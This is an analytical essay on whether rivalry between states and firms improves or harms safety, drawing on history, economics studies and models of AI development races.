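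In France, stronger central government seems to have reduced witch trials. *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France* (Johnson and Koyama, 2014) studied 21 regions between 1550 and 1700. Judges usually had to break the normal rules on torture and evidence to convict a witch, and frightened neighbours pressed local judges to do so. A trial in one town also spread fear to the next. In the paper's model, local courts ignore this effect, while a central court responsible for all the towns takes it into account and allows fewer trials. The data fit the model. When tax revenue per person, a measure of the central government's reach, rose by one standard deviation, the number of trials fell by about half.

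Leeson and Russ compared six countries and found a less consistent link with tax revenue, so the French result may not hold everywhere. The peace treaty reduced the competition and the central courts overruled the local authorities, so neither is an example of rivals learning from one another.

### The Atlantic slave trade

Portuguese traders were the first Europeans to ship large numbers of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. Dutch, English, French and Danish traders followed, and their governments fought over the business. The Dutch captured Portugal's main fort on the Gold Coast in 1637. In 1713, the settlement of a European war gave Britain the contract to supply enslaved people to Spain's American colonies. Historians estimate that traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships and that nearly 2 million died during the crossing.

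European states copied one another's success in the slave trade, just as they had copied firearms. The trade was profitable for them because other people suffered the harm. Governments gained revenue by licensing slave ships, whereas a king who drove out his best weavers lost the taxes they paid.

Opponents of abolition in the British Parliament also used competition as an argument. They warned that if Britain left the slave trade, France and other rivals would take over its share and just as many Africans would suffer.

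Resistance by enslaved people and a political campaign did more to end the slave trade than any rival's example. In 1791 enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began a revolt that destroyed France's richest colony. In Britain, campaigners organised mass petitions and a boycott of sugar grown by enslaved workers. Denmark's ban on the trade took effect in 1803, Britain banned it in 1807, and an American ban followed in 1808.

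The warning about rivals was partly right. About a quarter of all captives crossed the Atlantic after 1807, mostly to Brazil and Cuba. Britain spent decades pressing other countries to sign treaties against the slave trade, and its navy seized ships carrying captives off West Africa. Brazil began to enforce a ban only in 1850, after British warships entered its harbours. The trade to Cuba lasted until the 1860s.

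Political division did help in one way, because Britain could ban its own slave trade without waiting for France or Spain to agree. But the wider trade ended only when Britain, the strongest naval power, imposed the same rule on its competitors.

### The conditions for error correction

In a few well-known cases, rival states corrected one another's mistakes best when four conditions held. Because the cases are so few, this pattern is still a hypothesis.

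1. **The mistake mainly harms those who make it.** A state that persecutes its craftsmen becomes poorer and has a reason to stop. The slave trade failed this condition completely. Witch trials failed it in part, because each trial also spread fear to other towns.

2. **Others can see the result and tell what caused it.** Jurin's figures let French readers compare people who had been inoculated with people who had not. Nobody could make a similar comparison for witch trials. Diamond also concludes that competition helped Europe because the competitors could communicate freely.

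3. **People can move.** Bayle could write in Rotterdam what he could not write in France, and Prussia gained the skills of the Huguenots who settled there. Enslaved Africans had no such choice. It also matters that ideas can move, since Galileo spent his last years under house arrest while his book went to Leiden.

4. **There is time to copy.** France needed about 50 years to accept inoculation, and it could afford the delay because smallpox never threatened to destroy the country. The Aztecs had no such margin. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, and by 1521 he and his local allies had captured the Aztec capital. Whatever its rulers had learned about fighting the Spanish, they no longer had a state in which to use it.

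## How often did rivalry between states lead to arms races and war?

War was the worst consequence of Europe's political division. Between 1500 and 1799, France and England each fought foreign enemies in slightly more than half of all years, and Spain did so in about four out of five. People in a large empire could avoid many such wars. But empires also collapsed, and some collapses killed more people than any European war of the time.

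### The Thirty Years' War

The Thirty Years' War, the worst of Europe's early modern wars, began in 1618 as a struggle over power and religion inside the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of territories centred on modern Germany. Denmark, Sweden and France later joined. Wilson (2010), in *The Thirty Years War*, estimates that about 1.8 million soldiers and at least 3.2 million civilians died. The Empire lost at least a fifth of its people, a far greater proportional loss than in either world war. Mark (2022), in *Thirty Years' War*, puts the total higher, at about 8 million deaths. According to the magazine History Revealed, the Empire's population took around 60 years to recover.

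Wilson thinks governments could have avoided the Thirty Years War, shortened it or kept it from spreading, but that the issues were hard to settle and everyone involved put their own interests first. The number of parties made a settlement even harder. More than a hundred delegations took part in the peace talks in Westphalia, which lasted about four years while the armies went on fighting.

The war also helped keep Europe divided, because it ended in a stalemate that stopped the Habsburg dynasty from dominating the continent. Anyone who credits Europe's divisions with its later prosperity should therefore weigh the harm done by wars like this one against that benefit.

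### Why did war improve Europe's weapons?

Gunpowder weapons originated in China, but by the eighteenth century Europeans had the best ones. The economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, argues that this lead came from the form competition took in western Europe, not from competition alone. Rulers there fought one winner-take-all contest after another, a pattern Hoffman calls a tournament and describes with a simple model.

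Two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize worth P, such as territory, trade or glory. A ruler who fights pays a fixed cost b, for example to set up an army and a tax system, and then chooses an amount of military effort, z. Each unit of effort costs c₁ for the first ruler and c₂ for the second. The first ruler wins with probability z₁ / (z₁ + z₂), and the loser gets nothing.

If each ruler responds as well as possible to the other, their total effort is P / (c₁ + c₂), where P is the value of the prize. They make more effort when the prize is valuable and when raising troops and taxes is cheap. If the second ruler has the higher costs, that ruler will fight only if the prize is worth at least b × (1 + c₂/c₁)², where b is the fixed cost. The prize must therefore be worth at least four times the fixed cost if the rulers have equal costs, and at least 16 times if the second ruler's costs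 are three times the first's. An empire much stronger than its neighbours therefore faces few challengers and has little reason to spend heavily on weapons.

War produces new technology as a by-product. The more effort rulers put into fighting, the more chances they have to discover a better gun, ship or tactic, and rivals copy the best discoveries before the next war. Gunpowder weapons could keep improving only if rulers fought often, spent heavily, used these weapons rather than others, and could easily copy one another. China was at war about as often as France, but mostly against nomads, and for a long time cavalry was more useful against them than muskets or cannon.

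In this model, two equal rulers together spend half the value of the prize on trying to win it, not counting the fixed costs and the harm to their subjects. The wars that killed people also improved the weapons, so Europeans could not have had the improvements without the deaths. Hoffman also links the tournament to colonialism and the slave trade, whose victims gained nothing from the progress in gunnery.

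The argument applies much less to other kinds of innovation. Astronomers and printers benefited from having several rulers to choose from even when those rulers were at peace. So in principle, a society could keep the competition for scholars and merchants while limiting the competition for territory.

### Fewer wars and larger disasters in China

The comparison with China suggests that unity made wars less frequent but collapses more destructive. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2014) explains both effects with a model in which armies grow weaker with distance from their capital. An emperor who rules a whole continent needs an army only against outsiders and may leave distant regions poorly defended. Two kings who share the continent also arm against each other. Their subjects pay higher taxes, but more of them live where an army can protect them from invasion.

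Tax levels fit this account. In 1750 European governments collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person, or 27 percent of the cost of bare subsistence there, while the Chinese government collected about 12 grams, or 6 percent. European rulers spent most of the money on war. In seventeenth-century France, the military took more than 75 percent of revenue in war years.

A larger share of Europeans also served as soldiers. Koyama calculates that soldiers made up about 0.5 percent of China's population in 1700. The figure was about 2 percent in England and France in 1695, when both were at war, and 8.5 percent in Sweden in 1707. In these farming societies, the rest of the population had to grow the soldiers' food.

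In Ko and colleagues' model, lower taxes let China's population grow faster than Europe's in peacetime. But when invaders broke through or a dynasty fell, China could lose enormous numbers of people, as it did during the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, the Mongol conquests, and the fall of the Ming dynasty in the seventeenth century. China's population fell by roughly 30 million, or about a third, during the thirteenth century, probably because of a combination of war, the Mongol invasions and disease.

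Ko and colleagues argue that these collapses slowed innovation, because skills died with the people who had them and some techniques were no longer worth using in a smaller market. As evidence of China's instability, they report that the variance of its population between the years 0 and 1800 was about five times Europe's. This overstates the difference, because China had more people to begin with and growth raises variance as collapses do. The standard deviation was about 81 percent of average population in China and 66 percent in Europe.

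The timing of the population losses is better evidence. China's population fell sharply around the end of several dynasties, while the only visible fall in the European series comes from the Black Death. But these numbers are uncertain too. Official records put China's population at 7 million after the Han dynasty collapsed, but the failing government could no longer count everyone, and a modern estimate is 23 million.

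Unification usually took a great deal of fighting. Republican Rome was at war in 291 of the 310 years from 410 to 101 BCE, and Koyama estimates that about 5.3 percent of its population served in the army in 225 BCE. By 100 CE, when Rome ruled most of the world known to Romans, the share was 0.6 percent, and the emperors' subjects lived more peacefully than their ancestors had.

These histories are relevant to the choice between many AI developers and one because they show that the worst failure can be larger when failures are less frequent. Whether frequent small wars are safer in the long run than rare collapses depends on how bad the collapses are and whether people can recover from them.

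### Do arms races lead to war?

In an arms race, two rival states build up their forces quickly in response to each other. Many people believe this leads to war, as the rivalry between Britain and Germany did in 1914. Others believe that a state keeps the peace by preparing for war, because its rivals are less tempted to attack a strong state. Political scientists have tried to settle the question by counting cases.

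Michael Wallace's 1979 study examined 99 serious disputes from 1816 to 1965. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes with an arms race (82 percent) and in 3 of the 71 without one (4 percent).

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised how Wallace had coded the cases. Wallace's index could count a very fast build-up by one state as a race even if the other had hardly responded. Wallace had also split the world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate case, which gave those two wars great weight in the results. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, in the last weeks of the Second World War.

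After Diehl recoded the data, war followed 3 of the 12 disputes that came after a mutual build-up (25 percent) and 10 of the 74 other disputes (14 percent). With so few cases, this gap could easily be due to chance. Diehl also pointed out that almost 77 percent of the wars began without an arms race. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because arms races were so rare that most wars would have begun without one even if every arms race had doubled the risk.

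In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) then repeated the test with several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes. Every time, disputes with an arms race were more likely to become wars, and the difference was statistically significant. With Diehl's measure and a longer list of disputes, for example, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race became wars (26 percent), compared with 17 of 204 without one (8 percent). Leaving out the pairs of countries from the world wars changed little. Sample also found that many of the arms races that Wallace and Diehl had classed as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years.

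All these studies started from disputes, so they left out any case in which arming had prevented one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, corrected this by first listing the arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars, whereas they should have had fewer disputes if arming deterred opponents.

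States also arm when they already expect to fight, so the correlation between arms races and war does not show that arming causes war. Suppose 100 disputes are over vital territory and 100 are over minor matters, and 30 percent of the vital disputes and 5 percent of the minor ones end in war whether or not the states arm. If states arm before 80 of the vital disputes and 20 of the minor ones, war follows 25 percent of the disputes with an arms race and 10 percent of those without. These rates are close to what Sample found, even though arming has no effect in this example.

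Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked researchers to test whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. A direct link is plausible when one side fears that it will soon fall behind. In 1914 some German generals preferred an early war to one after 1917, when they expected Russia to complete its rearmament. Arms races could also lead to war indirectly, by deepening mistrust and helping politicians who favour force.

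Gibler and colleagues tried to account for existing hostility by modelling the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate steps, and still found that arms races were associated with both. But no list of disputes records how likely leaders thought war was when they decided to arm, so that expectation may still explain some of the link. The statistics give good reason to doubt that conventional arms races keep the peace, though they are much weaker evidence that arms races cause wars. On Sample's figures, about three in four disputes with an arms race did not become wars.

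### The atomic bomb after the German threat

A race to develop a new weapon can also cause harm without starting a war, for example if governments misjudge their rivals or hide accidents. The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, is the best-known case of a race that continued after the rival dropped out.

Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists joined because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. One was the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who arrived at the Los Alamos laboratory in early 1944. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he says this fear was his only reason for working on the bomb. The scale of the American effort soon made him doubt that Germany could match it while fighting a war.

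In November 1944, American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The United States continued working on its bomb anyway and held the first test eight months later.

Rotblat left the project in December 1944. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay about that decision, describes why other scientists with similar concerns stayed. Most often, they wanted to know whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalls that General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

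The story of Rotblat's departure may be too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a biographer's argument that the British pushed him out because they were in a dispute with Groves over French scientists and found it easier to remove everyone who was not British from their team. Rotblat had also stayed for about eight months after hearing Groves's remark. Whatever his motives, the government did not need a German rival to continue the project, because by then it had other uses for the bomb. People who join a race to stop one opponent may have no say over what happens when that opponent turns out to be far behind.

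### The missile gap

Soviet engineers launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Americans feared that the same rocket technology would soon give the Soviet Union hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) shows that official estimates were far too high. In December 1957, intelligence analysts thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960, they forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. By September 1961, they put the actual number at 10 to 25, and they later lowered that estimate too. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a discussion among historians and a former intelligence officer, the journalist Fred Kaplan puts the total for 1961 at four.

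Soviet secrecy was one cause of the error. American analysts could not see most of the places where missiles might be, so they refused to conclude from a lack of evidence that there were few. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made more accurate estimates, which suggests that American assumptions about Soviet aims also played a part. Kaplan adds that the US Air Force had a budget to protect, and higher estimates of Soviet missiles strengthened the case for American ones.

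The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by bluffing, because an opponent bluffing from weakness can look much like one preparing to attack. On the same panel, the historian Tim Naftali explains that Khrushchev bluffed because he knew his country was behind and feared that the Americans would take advantage of it. Soviet records indicate that he and his colleagues were afraid of an American first strike and were not planning one themselves.

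In 1961, better evidence, including satellite photographs, corrected the estimate within months, but the build-up continued. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had overtaken it in land-based intercontinental missiles.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet germ-weapons programme involved both a misjudgment of a rival and a serious accident. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning them. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior managers, later said he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. He changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites in 1991.

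In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took away hospital records. After President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, the American biologist Matthew Meselson led a team that mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and farm animals had died along the same line up to about 50 kilometres away.

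People living near the plant could not object to a danger they did not know about, and doctors had to treat them without being told what had happened. Secrecy also protected the programme, which continued for more than a decade after the accident. The weapons harmed the people they were supposed to defend, and the American programme that seemed to justify them no longer existed.

### Deterrence or luck?

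Despite such mistakes, great powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other. One explanation is deterrence. If both sides can hit back after a surprise attack, for example with missiles from submarines, neither can expect to gain from striking first. On this view, rivalry kept the peace. Supporters can point out that the United States, the only country to use nuclear weapons in war, did so in 1945, when no other country had them. However, it was already fighting a world war, and it did not use them again in the four years before the first Soviet test.

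Another explanation is luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped small warning charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and a senior officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him not to. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. These cases may show that trained people act carefully when the stakes are high, but a different officer might have made a different choice.

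We cannot infer how dangerous the rivalry was from the absence of nuclear war. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years, since the Soviet test of 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 46 percent. The chance would have been about 10 percent at a yearly risk of 3 percent, and about 93 percent at a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. The record makes a very high risk unlikely, but it is consistent with both a small risk and one that few people would knowingly accept.

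Deterrence and luck may both have helped prevent nuclear war. Fear of retaliation gives leaders a strong reason not to start a war on purpose, but it offers less protection against accidents and false alarms. Governments reduced those dangers partly by sharing some nuclear safety devices with their enemies. But they also kept missiles ready to launch within minutes, which may have made deterrence more convincing but left officers like Petrov very little time to check whether a warning was real.

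## Does competition make other risky industries less safe?

Most frontier developers are companies, so other companies and research teams may be a better guide to their behaviour than rival states. Companies compete for customers or credit rather than territory, and they usually work under a government that can punish them. Economists can also compare thousands of laboratories or testing stations, far more than the few dozen wars available to historians.

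### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Spending longer on a protein improves the result but raises the risk that a rival will publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured the effect of this pressure using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. The scores let them measure the quality of the work separately from the importance of the protein.

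Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein would attract from facts known before the work began, such as its organism and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than proteins at the 10th. Teams also finished work on them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of their work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

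Promising proteins might be harder to work on. To check, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which governments fund to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories, so they have less reason to race. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more promising, but less steeply than at other laboratories. The difference between the two slopes implies that competition shortened work on the most promising proteins by more than four months and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

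The structural genomics groups worked on simpler proteins on average, so this comparison is reliable only if promise and difficulty are related in the same way for both kinds of laboratory. Hill and Stein therefore also ran an experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told a random subset that a rival was probably working on it too. Those told about a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4 percent lower. A larger survey covering other sciences gave similar results. People may behave differently in a real race, but the experiment is stronger evidence that competition makes scientists hurry than that it makes them skip checks.

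Later teams eventually made up about three-quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

Scientists can rush even when the prize is modest. An earlier study of the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish their work.

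### Car inspectors who compete for drivers

Many governments license private garages to test car exhausts. Drivers want their cars to pass, and a false pass mostly harms other people who breathe the air. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year, so the station lost repair work as well as test fees.

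Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, a small effect. About 7 percent of cars failed, so one more nearby competitor led a station to pass roughly one in a hundred of the cars it would otherwise have failed.

Several comparisons suggest that the cause was cheating to keep customers. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when more stations operated nearby. The effect was concentrated in cars made before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate. New stations responded more strongly to nearby rivals than established ones. Still, Bennett and colleagues inferred the cheating from pass rates and did not retest the cars.

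Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) found a much larger effect in Chile. Their paper, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. The government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area, and between 2013 and 2024 it added firms in 13 areas. After a new firm entered, the pass rate for exhaust tests at existing firms rose from about 90 to 95 percent, so they rejected half as many polluting cars. Fine-particle pollution at nearby monitoring stations rose by about 20 percent.

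The largest change came when a monopoly gained its first rival. Further rivals made little difference, which may explain the small effect in New York, where most stations already had plenty of competition. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, a city with several inspection firms, they also found almost no effect.

The pollution result is less certain than the pass-rate result. The government usually added firms because the number of cars was growing, and more cars would have increased pollution even if every inspector had been honest. For pass rates, Barahona and colleagues could follow the same cars and firms over time.

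Chilean inspectors also became more lenient in checking brakes and other safety equipment, but accidents did not detectably increase. This may be because drivers notice bad brakes and have them repaired for their own safety, but have little reason to repair an exhaust that mainly harms other people.

Manufacturers can cheat on emissions tests too. Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the cars ran during them. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, researchers who modelled the car market found that stronger competition led to more of this kind of cheating.

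### Airlines after deregulation

Until 1978 the American government controlled airline fares and routes. When it stopped, many people feared that airlines would save money by neglecting maintenance and training. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports that accidents per million flights fell by 54 percent from the decade before deregulation to the decade after. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

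Accident rates had been falling for decades, so the improvement doesn't show that competition made flying safer. Rose found that accidents after 1978 stayed close to the trend from 1955 to 1977, though slightly above it from 1987 to 1990. Better aircraft may have hidden some harm from competition. But neglected maintenance would probably have caused more accidents from equipment failure, and these fell by 71 percent, more than accidents as a whole.

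New airlines had a more worrying record. Their passengers faced about a 1 in 870,000 risk of death per flight, compared with about 1 in 12 million on established airlines. But only 3 of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, and each of those had one fatal crash, so chance could explain much of the gap. On most other measures, such as total accidents, new airlines were no worse.

Competition could also affect safety by reducing profits. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) followed 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, its expected accident rate the next year fell by about 7 percent. The link was strongest for smaller airlines and absent for the largest. It also held for the same airline over time, so differences between good and bad managers don't fully explain it. Rose warned against using this result to argue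 for or against deregulation without knowing how deregulation changed profits.

However, a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*). Managers just short of a financial target may be the most tempted to cut safety spending.

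Passengers' choices did little to keep airlines safe. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of travellers who would have booked that type of aircraft avoided it for two weeks, but the effect had mostly faded within eight weeks. Safety regulation probably did more, since deregulation removed controls on fares and routes but left the Federal Aviation Administration's safety rules in place. In 1978 the agency tightened its rules for small commuter airlines, and their passenger death rate fell by more than half.

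Cheaper flights also led people to fly instead of drive, and driving is much more dangerous. One estimate was that this saved about 1,700 lives a year. Rose thought this was far too high, but even a fifth of it would be more than the number of American airline passengers killed in any year of the 1980s.

### Hospitals with fixed prices

In 2006 the English National Health Service began offering patients a choice of five hospitals for planned treatment. The government also fixed the price of almost every treatment, so a hospital could attract patients only by offering better or faster care. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared about 160 hospitals before and after the change. Some had many rivals nearby and others few, so the reform should have affected them differently.

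Before the reform, death rates were higher where hospitals had more rivals, but afterwards they were lower there. Gaynor and colleagues concluded that competition saved lives without raising costs. Propper had found the opposite in earlier work on the 1990s, when English hospitals also competed on price and the public had very little information about quality. Hospitals then had a reason to save money in ways that patients and health authorities could not see.

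The main evidence for the 2006 reform comes from deaths after heart attacks. But people having heart attacks don't compare hospitals, so the result depends on the assumption that hospitals competing for other patients improve their care in general. Gaynor and colleagues also looked at deaths from all causes and found the same reversal.

For some planned operations, the same reform seems to have made care worse. *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2021) found that hospitals with more rivals lowered the quality of hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer. This is probably because the fixed price was too low, and a hospital that loses money on each operation has no financial reason to attract more patients.

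### The dispute over banks

Economists disagree most about banking. Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that competition had made American banks take more risks. A banking licence is valuable when the government limits the number of banks, and the owners lose it if their bank fails. Suppose a cautious strategy earns the owners 5 and keeps the licence. A gamble has an even chance of earning 14 or bankrupting the bank, in which case the deposit insurer pays the customers and the owners get nothing. If the licence is worth 10, caution is worth 15 to the owners and the gamble is worth 12 on average. If competition reduces the value of the licence to 2, caution is worth 7 and the gamble 8.

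Keeley's data on large American banks from 1970 to 1986 fit this account. Banks with more market power held more capital against losses and paid less interest on large deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer. But these data measure risk rather than actual failures, and profitable banks may differ from others in many ways.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in 2005 that Keeley had left out the banks' borrowers. A bank with few rivals can charge more interest on loans, and higher interest makes risky projects more attractive to borrowers. Suppose a firm borrows 100 and can choose between a safe project that returns 110 and a risky one that returns 116 half the time and nothing otherwise. At 3 percent interest, it expects a profit of 7 from the safe project and 6.5 from the risky one. At 6 percent, it expects 4 from the safe project and 5 from the risky one. More competition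 between banks would then lower interest rates, lead firms to choose safer projects and result in fewer bad loans.

Their argument was theoretical, and both effects can operate at once. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo showed in 2010 that cheaper loans also leave a bank with less income from good borrowers to cover its losses on bad ones. In their model, adding banks to a very concentrated market can make bank failure less likely, but adding more to a crowded market makes it more likely.

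### What separates the good cases from the bad

The industries differ in whether buyers could judge safety, who suffered when it was poor, and whether a regulator set a minimum standard.

| Activity | Could buyers judge safety or quality? | Who bore the harm? | Was there a minimum standard? | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein research | Yes, but only after publication | Later researchers and funders | No general one | Faster, lower-quality work |
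| Exhaust tests | Drivers mainly wanted a pass | The public | Yes, but stations could evade it | More false passes |
| Airlines | Poorly | Passengers, crews and the airline | Yes, with close supervision | No clear loss of safety |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly, from published data | Patients | Yes, with fixed prices | Fewer deaths, but worse hip and knee care |
| Banks | Insured depositors had little reason to try | Deposit insurers, taxpayers and borrowers | Yes, on capital | Disputed |

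Buyers' ability to judge safety cannot explain the whole pattern, since airline passengers were poor judges and flying still became safer. A plane crash kills customers, destroys the airline's aircraft and brings investigators, whereas a false pass on an exhaust test pleases the customer and is hard to detect. New York audited its testing stations nearly 7,000 times in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licences, yet the link between competition and leniency appeared in the years up to and including 2010. A minimum standard therefore helps most when the regulator can see whether companies meet it. Five industries are too few to prove this, and the studies measured different things.

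### Which industries does AI resemble?

For everyday faults, AI is fairly similar to the English hospitals. Customers soon notice if a model invents facts or writes code that fails, and they can switch to another developer. Competition should push developers to fix such faults, at least where checking an answer is easier than producing it.

Catastrophic risks are more like car exhaust. A company that buys a faster model benefits from the speed, but almost all the victims of a biological attack or a loss of control would be other people. The buyer also can't judge that risk by using the model. Some customers want less caution because a model that refuses fewer requests is more useful to them, just as drivers want their cars to pass an emissions test.

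A developer's owners have some reason to be careful, because a catastrophe would hurt them too. But like a bank's owners, they can't lose more money than they invested, while the damage could be far larger. AI regulators also have less evidence to draw on than aviation regulators, who learned which rules were needed from decades of crashes and near misses. A low number of AI disasters so far is weak evidence about the chance of a very large one.

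The protein studies are most relevant to testing before a release, which a developer can also cut short to save time. Biologists could repeat a hurried experiment later, at extra expense, but repeating a model's tests after release would not undo a catastrophe it had already caused or retrieve weights that thousands of people had downloaded.

Exhaust testing resembles the auditing of AI developers even more closely. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who finds too many problems may lose business to a more lenient one. Barahona and colleagues suggest giving each area a single inspection firm, chosen by public tender, or assigning each driver to a station. A government could similarly assign auditors to AI developers, so that auditors have no reason to compete on leniency but developers can still compete with one another.

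## Why might more AI developers mean less safety?

An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people other than those who caused it. If the first developer to build a very powerful system also stood to gain a great deal, every developer would have a strong reason to hurry. Economists and philosophers have used mathematical models of such a race to study when more developers make it more dangerous. The results depend on the models' assumptions, and some conflict because those assumptions differ.

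### Why a team gives up safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, and the race ends.
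4. That AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams are closely matched and a slight cut in safety can decide the race.

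Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, since the AI works with probability *s* and the team cares who owns it to the degree *e*. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The gain, *se*/μ, equals the cost, 1/*n*, when

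*s* = μ / (*en*).

"Racing to the Precipice", by Armstrong and colleagues, models a race among *n* teams that don't know how capable they or their rivals are. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each team minds a rival winning, and μ measures how much capability matters, compared with cutting safety, in deciding the winner. If μ/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). When μ and *e* are both 1, that is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. A team with many rivals is unlikely to win, so it loses little by making its own AI more dangerous. Halving the enmity lowers the two figures to 0 and 60 percent, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

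### What the teams know about each other

More knowledge usually makes this race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, the less capable teams take more risks to make up the difference. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, reports a similar pattern.

If every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A team far ahead can afford to be completely safe, while a team just ahead takes almost no precautions. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *e* is 1 and μ is 2:

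| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

One exception is that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. For example, with enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of capability (μ) at 1, two teams have a 42 percent chance of disaster if they know each other's capability and 56 percent if each knows only its own.

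The other exception is that more teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3 to 1.3 percent. In this case, only a team with low capability takes risks, and it can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows.

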